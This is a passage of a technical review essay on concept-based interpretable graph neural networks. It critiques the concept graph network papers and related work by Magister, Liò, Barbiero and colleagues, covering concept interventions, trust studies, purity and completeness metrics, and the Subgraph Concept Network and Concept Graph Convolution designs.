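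A bigger problem is that the data contain no correct code for any node, because a CGN has no concept labels. In an ordinary concept bottleneck, a user can check a predicted concept, such as whether a bird has a red wing, against a label. Magister and colleagues describe an expert who inspects the neighbourhood, but they report no participants and give no procedure for choosing the new codes.

Perhaps they used the task labels. A program could find each misclassified node, look up its true class, and assign it a code that the LEN already links to that class. Accuracy would then almost inevitably approach 100%. The result would confirm that the LEN responds to its concepts, but not that people can improve the model by correcting them. Nothing in the preprint confirms this explanation or rules it out.

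On the synthetic datasets, even a real expert correcting the concepts would partly be supplying the answer. In BA-Shapes, anyone who sees that a node is at the top of a house already knows its class. Interventions are more interesting when the concept is easier to recognise than the label, as with a ring in a molecule. But in Mutagenicity, the team could not name some of the concepts, and rings did not determine the class.

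The example also starts from a node that the user knows is misclassified. In practice, a user rarely knows this, and a mistaken correction could turn a right prediction into a wrong one. A fairer test would give people a random sample of nodes without their labels, let them correct any concepts they thought were wrong, and count both the improvements and the new errors.

### Whether interventions build trust

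The 2022 preprint's abstract states that interventions "can increase human trust as well as significantly improve model performance". *Human Interventions in Concept Graph Networks*, the workshop version, moved this claim to the top of its list of results. *Concept Distillation in Graph Neural Networks* dropped the word "significantly" but kept the claim about trust. The preprint describes no study with human participants and no measurement of trust, so the claim about trust is a hypothesis.

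Magister and colleagues open the preprint by stating that trust requires both high performance and interpretable decisions. They cite *Trust in AI* (2022) for this, but Shen argues nearly the opposite there, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run a model at will is both.

Shen defines trusting a model as expecting it to succeed at a specified task on specified data, and argues that the most direct evidence for this is how the model behaves when someone tests it. A person who can run the model on any input can collect this evidence without looking inside. Doctors, for example, rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Understanding a model's internals is often not enough to justify trust, just as a good theory of how a drug works doesn't replace a clinical trial.

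Running a model is sufficient in principle, but Shen acknowledges that testing can take enormous effort. Interpretability can reduce that effort. If a user learns that a model identifies chocolate sauce by detecting spoons, they can predict its mistakes without thousands of trials. A CGN's rules could help in the same way if they are accurate. Interventions also fit Shen's view better than they fit the preprint's, since they let a user test how the model responds to different concepts.

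Shen adds that the goal should be calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the model's reliability. Too much trust can be harmful. In the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the pilots kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed. A study that found that interventions increase trust in CGNs would therefore also have to show that the trust was justified.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) reports such studies on concept bottleneck models for images. Twelve dermatology experts each diagnosed ten skin lesions with help from a model that was right about seven of them. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from either an accurate or a less accurate model. Some participants saw only the model's advice, others also saw its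 concepts, and others could change the concepts with sliders.

Interventions generally made the concepts more accurate, but they improved predictions only for the less accurate Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weighed the concepts differently than the participants did. They also note that the gains in the original work on concept bottlenecks came from an automated test, in which a program replaced wrong concept values with the true ones.

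The participants' own decisions barely changed. Experts who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, and the Blackjack study found no significant effect either. Showing the concepts without sliders did help Blackjack players with the accurate model, who chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% when they saw only the advice. Five of the 12 experts and 29 of the 52 Blackjack players who had sliders never used them.

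The two studies had different results for trust. Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. This is a rough proxy, since a competent person will often agree with a competent model. Experts who didn't intervene agreed with the model's initial diagnosis 81.8% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time. When experts intervened, the figure was 65.6%, much closer to the model's real accuracy. Blackjack players agreed with the model more often when they intervened (86.7% against 77.1%), but their accuracy did not rise significantly, which Furby and colleagues interpret as a sign of over-trust. They suspect that people who know less about a task tend to follow the model when unsure.

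These participants had an easier job than a CGN user would. Their concepts were already named, such as "plaque" or the value of the dealer's first card, and each slider controlled one concept. A CGN user must first work out what a cluster means from a few drawings, then choose a new code whose individual positions may have no meaning.

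## Judging the concepts, and the designs that followed

A concept module is worth adding if the network stays accurate and its concepts are better than those a user could get by clustering an ordinary GNN after training. Magister and colleagues tested both conditions on the seven datasets from the GCExplainer study. For each dataset, they trained a CGN and an ordinary GNN of the same size, applied GCExplainer to the ordinary one, and repeated this with five random seeds.

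The CGN was about as accurate as the ordinary GNN on most datasets and about 8 points more accurate on Tree-Cycles. Its completeness was up to about 12% higher than GCExplainer's, and clearly higher on Tree-Grid, BA-Shapes, BA-Community and Mutagenicity. It was lower only on Reddit-Binary, which the team attributes to one of the five runs. On the synthetic datasets, the CGN's purity scores were close to zero and matched or beat GCExplainer's. They were slightly worse than GCExplainer's on Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary.

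The abstract of *Concept Distillation in Graph Neural Networks* reports that, on average, completeness was 4.8% higher and purity scores were 36.5% lower, where lower is better. The improvement in purity may be very small in absolute terms if the scores were already near zero. For example, a fall from 0.2 edits to 0.127 is a 36.5% reduction but would be too small to notice in the drawings.

In the preprint's extra tests with three other message-passing layers on BA-Shapes and BA-Community, completeness was higher than GCExplainer's in five of the six cases. Purity was better on BA-Shapes with all three layers but slightly worse on BA-Community.

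### What the scores hide

The purity score in this comparison is the minimum over all concepts, because the team wanted to compare the best concepts each method found. One perfect cluster is therefore enough for a perfect score of zero, however mixed the others are. Taking the minimum also favours methods that produce more clusters. If each cluster independently had a 5% chance of scoring zero, the best of 10 clusters would score zero about 40% of the time, and the best of 100 about 99% of the time.

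GCExplainer had only 10 or 30 clusters, while the CGN could form hundreds of codes or more. Purity is meaningless for the CGN's one-node concepts because there is no second example to compare.

As in the GCExplainer study, the score leaves out large drawings, but the limit here is lower, at 10 to 13 nodes depending on the dataset. In BA-Grid, a four-hop drawing around a node near the attaching edge reaches well into the base graph and probably exceeds the limit. The score would then come mainly from nodes on the far side of the grid, whose surroundings look alike anyway.

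The completeness comparison is uneven too. The decision tree received only a cluster number for GCExplainer, but for the CGN it received the concept encoding, which elsewhere in the preprint means the vector before rounding. If the tree used that vector, it could separate nodes that share a concept code, and the CGN's completeness score would overstate how much the visible concepts explain.

However, more clusters don't always help. In the original GCExplainer study, completeness on BA-Shapes stopped rising after 10 clusters, so the CGN's lead there probably has another cause. The number of clusters could matter more on Mutagenicity, where the GCExplainer team suspected that 30 were too few. A fairer test would give k-means as many clusters as the CGN had codes, and give the decision tree only the cluster or code as input.

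Later results offer a rough check. In 2026, Magister and Liò added the module's scaled softmax to a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard type of GNN, and measured its completeness on the same synthetic datasets. Here are the scores next to those from the 2021 GCExplainer study:

| Dataset | GCExplainer, 2021 (%) | GCN with scaled softmax, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 96.4 | 95.3 |
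| BA-Community | 67.8 | 61.0 |
| BA-Grid | 100.0 | 94.0 |
| Tree-Cycles | 94.9 | 77.5 |
| Tree-Grid | 96.5 | 84.0 |

The older method is ahead on all five. The networks and training differed, and Magister and Liò don't mention a LEN in their version, so this doesn't overturn the 2022 result. But it suggests that the module's advantage depends a lot on the setup. The accuracy gain on Tree-Cycles also looks sensitive to the setup, since the 2026 network averaged 84.6% there, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 92%.

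Magister and colleagues themselves name two main limitations. First, each node has only one concept. A carbon atom in a ring and next to an NO₂ group must have a single code, so the network either loses one of these facts or creates a separate concept for the combination. Second, the drawings, like GCExplainer's, include neighbours unrelated to the concept. Showing only what the examples share would help, but finding it takes too much computation.

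### Concepts for whole graphs

When a CGN classifies a whole graph, averaging the node encodings blurs the concepts. In April 2026, Magister, Alexander Norcliffe, Iulia Duta and Liò, this time without Barbiero, published results that show how badly this can affect the explanation.

One of their datasets, STARS, consists of random graphs with one to four star shapes attached, and the task is to tell whether there is one star, two, or more. A CGN was right 98.9% of the time. A decision tree given only the CGN's concepts for the whole graph was right 41.5% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%, so those concepts don't show why the CGN gets the answer right. The likely reason is that each extra star shifts the average a little, which is enough for the classifier, but rounding the values to 0 or 1 erases the shift.

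The team's solution, the Subgraph Concept Network (SCN), keeps different parts of the graph apart for longer:

1. Message passing and a concept module give each node a concept encoding, as in a CGN.
2. Another graph layer and a softmax divide each node among K clusters. A node might belong 90% to one cluster and 10% to another.
3. For each cluster, the network scales the nodes by their shares and weakens edges between nodes that belong to different clusters. It then runs a separate set of message-passing layers and forms new node concepts.
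4. The network averages the nodes of each cluster, weighted by their shares, and turns the result into a subgraph concept.
5. A small neural network gives each subgraph concept an importance score between 0 and 1. The K scores together represent the graph, and the final layer predicts the label from them.

The weighted average protects small structures. In the earlier example of an NO₂ group in a 53-atom molecule, the plain average was 0.057. If a cluster contains 90% of each NO₂ atom and 2% of each other atom, the weighted average is 2.7/3.7 = 0.73.

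Training for accuracy alone might put every node in the same cluster, so the team added four penalties. These penalties push the network to assign each node mostly to one cluster, to keep connected nodes together, to use all the clusters, and to put similar nodes from different graphs in the same cluster. The last is necessary because the final layer relies on each score, say the third, meaning the same thing in every graph.

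The penalty meant to encourage connectedness may partly defeat its purpose, because it also discourages nodes without an edge between them from sharing a cluster. A 3-by-3 grid has 36 pairs of nodes but only 12 edges, so the other 24 pairs add to the penalty when the whole grid is in one cluster.

### How the SCN compares

The closest competing method is Global Interactive Pattern learning (GIP), which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unveiling Global Interactive Patterns across Graphs*. GIP also clusters the nodes, but then shrinks each cluster to a single node. It compares the smaller graph with learned prototypes by counting the walks they share, and predicts the class from the similarity scores. In the paper's tests, GIP was more accurate than six other interpretable models on five of seven datasets, often by less than a percentage point. It also trained much faster than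 ProtGNN, the earlier prototype method, taking about 8 minutes instead of 2.5 hours on one set of molecules.

The SCN team ran GIP alongside two kinds of CGN. One averages the nodes, and the other first merges them with DiffPool, an older layer that learns to cluster nodes. The average accuracy over five seeds was:

| Dataset | SCN (%) | CGN, averaging (%) | CGN, DiffPool (%) | GIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
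| Grid | 99.4 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid-House | 89.5 | 80.4 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| STARS | 99.1 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| House-Colour | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 80.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Reddit-Binary | 91.2 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 88.9 |

Grid-House is the most informative test. A graph belongs to the positive class if it contains a grid or a house but not both, so a network can't succeed by detecting only one motif. The SCN scores 9 points higher than the plain CGN, which supports keeping subgraphs apart, but GIP makes no mistakes. On both real-world datasets, the SCN has the highest average, by margins small enough that its confidence interval overlaps with at least one competitor's.

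High accuracy doesn't guarantee a readable explanation. When the SCN team drew GIP's prototypes for the Grid dataset, they couldn't find a grid in any of them, although GIP had classified every graph correctly. They acknowledge that GIP's settings may have been poor, since they chose them to match the SCN's. Wang and colleagues did get recognisable patterns from GIP on a dataset of their own.

The SCN's drawings are clearer. On the Grid dataset, one subgraph concept picks out the grid in several graphs. In a Grid-House example, however, the grid and the house are in the same cluster although they aren't connected, which hides the combination that determines the class.

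The importance scores are also hard to interpret, and their name is misleading. In one House-Colour graph, a green house determines the class, but the subgraph that contains it scores only 0.03, the lowest of all. The team explains that nothing in training ties a high score to importance, so the network may use values near 0 to mark important subgraphs.

The completeness results also need care, because the team's text doesn't match their tables. The team write that the SCN's completeness on Grid-House is 97.6% and compare it with an accuracy of 99.4%. In their tables, both numbers are for Grid, and the completeness for Grid-House is 82.3%.

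Even the correct figure overstates how complete the subgraph concepts are, because the decision tree also received the importance scores, which the SCN uses to make its predictions. With the subgraph concepts alone, completeness falls to 57.4% on Grid-House and 56.6% on Mutagenicity, not much better than guessing between two classes. A user who looks only at the subgraph concepts misses most of what the SCN uses.

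The SCN also requires the user to set the number of clusters, a choice that the concept module was meant to remove. With too few clusters, separate motifs merge, as in the Grid-House example. With ten clusters on Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, the nodes were less firmly assigned, and the team suspects that ten was too many.

They compared the SCN only with CGN variants and GIP because they knew of no other concept-based interpretable architecture. *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026), which appeared a month earlier, describes one that scores each graph against a predefined set of subgraph concepts, then predicts the class from the scores with a linear layer. A comparison would have shown what a network gains or loses by discovering its own concepts.

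### Concepts at every layer

A CGN forms its concepts after message passing has finished, so the concepts don't show how the network arrived at them. The Concept Graph Convolution, which Magister and Liò also published in April 2026, is a message-passing layer that forms concepts itself, so a network built from these layers has a set of concepts after every round of message passing.

The layer keeps two vectors for each node i: an ordinary embedding uᵢ and a concept encoding qᵢ. It multiplies both by the same trained weights W and mixes them:

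hᵢ = (1 − η)uᵢW + ηqᵢW

It then decides how much each neighbour j contributes:

wᵢⱼ = (1 − γ)Ãᵢⱼ + γαᵢⱼ

Here Ãᵢⱼ depends only on the graph's structure and is smaller for nodes with many connections. The attention weight αᵢⱼ depends on the concept encodings of the two nodes. For each node, the layer adds up the contributions from the node and its neighbours, and the scaled softmax turns the sum into a new concept encoding. Training sets η and γ, and a penalty pulls both towards 0.8 to encourage the network to rely on concepts. A "pure" version drops the ordinary embeddings.

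Users can judge from γ how seriously to take the attention weights. In one BA-Shapes example, a node at the bottom of a house gives its two neighbours in the house weights of 0.48 and 0.34, and a neighbour in the base graph 0.18. These weights favour the house, as a good explanation should, but γ is only 0.10, so they have little effect on the total weights. If the structural weight were 0.3 for each neighbour, the total weights would be almost equal, at 0.318, 0.304 and 0.288. For most of the node-labelling tasks, γ stayed below 0.4 in most layers despite the penalty.

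Magister and Liò compared both versions with the GCN with a scaled softmax described above. Some of the accuracy results were:

| Dataset | Concept Graph Convolution (%) | Pure version (%) | GCN with scaled softmax (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 98.9 | 98.7 | 96.9 |
| BA-Community | 69.6 | 82.7 | 70.6 |
| Tree-Cycles | 97.7 | 97.0 | 84.6 |
| Grid-House | 55.4 | 55.5 | 63.0 |
| House-Colour | 98.4 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
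| Mutagenicity | 77.4 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| Reddit-Binary | 87.6 | 84.8 | 73.0 |

They write that the new layer beats the GCN on all the synthetic datasets, but their table shows the GCN ahead on BA-Community, Grid-House and House-Colour. On Grid-House, both versions are barely better than chance.

The large gain on Reddit-Binary may also be partly due to a weak baseline. The plain CGN in the SCN experiments reached 90.5% on that dataset with the same listed number of layers, layer width, learning rate and training epochs. It also reached 80.4% on Grid-House. The two baselines aren't identical, but they are similar enough that 17-point gaps between them make small differences between designs hard to trust.

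The best argument for the new layer comes from the Mutagenicity dataset. In a three-layer network, Magister and Liò found a clear NO₂ concept after the second layer but not after the third, probably because information from the wider neighbourhood had obscured it. Someone who looked only at the final layer's concepts, as in a CGN, would have missed it.

Magister and Liò report no harm from repeating the scaled softmax in every layer, but they warn about vanishing gradients, which would leave the early layers almost untrained. One of their results fits this warning. When they added layers to the network trained on BA-Shapes, the early layers' concepts became less complete, which they attribute to smaller training updates in those layers. Completeness was highest with three layers, and accuracy was highest with five.

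### Barbiero's other route

Barbiero has mostly studied how a model combines concepts that people have already named, rather than how to discover concepts in a GNN. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) introduced *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, for concepts that involve several things. Such a model can learn that Abe is Bart's grandparent if someone is both Abe's child and Bart's parent. It learns from labelled examples, and a person must specify which relations it may combine. When Magister and Liò tried these models on BA-Community, the models reached 92.2%, well above the Concept Graph Convolution, but they started from the embeddings of two ordinary GNN layers, which remain unexplained. In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) use a graph whose nodes are concepts, such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick" in photos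 of faces. The model learns which concepts to infer from which others, so correcting one can also correct those that depend on it. On the face photos, seven corrections raised accuracy on the remaining labels by about 15 points. The graph's arrows describe how the model reasons, which need not match how the world works. For example, a model could infer smoking from lung cancer and still predict heart attacks well.
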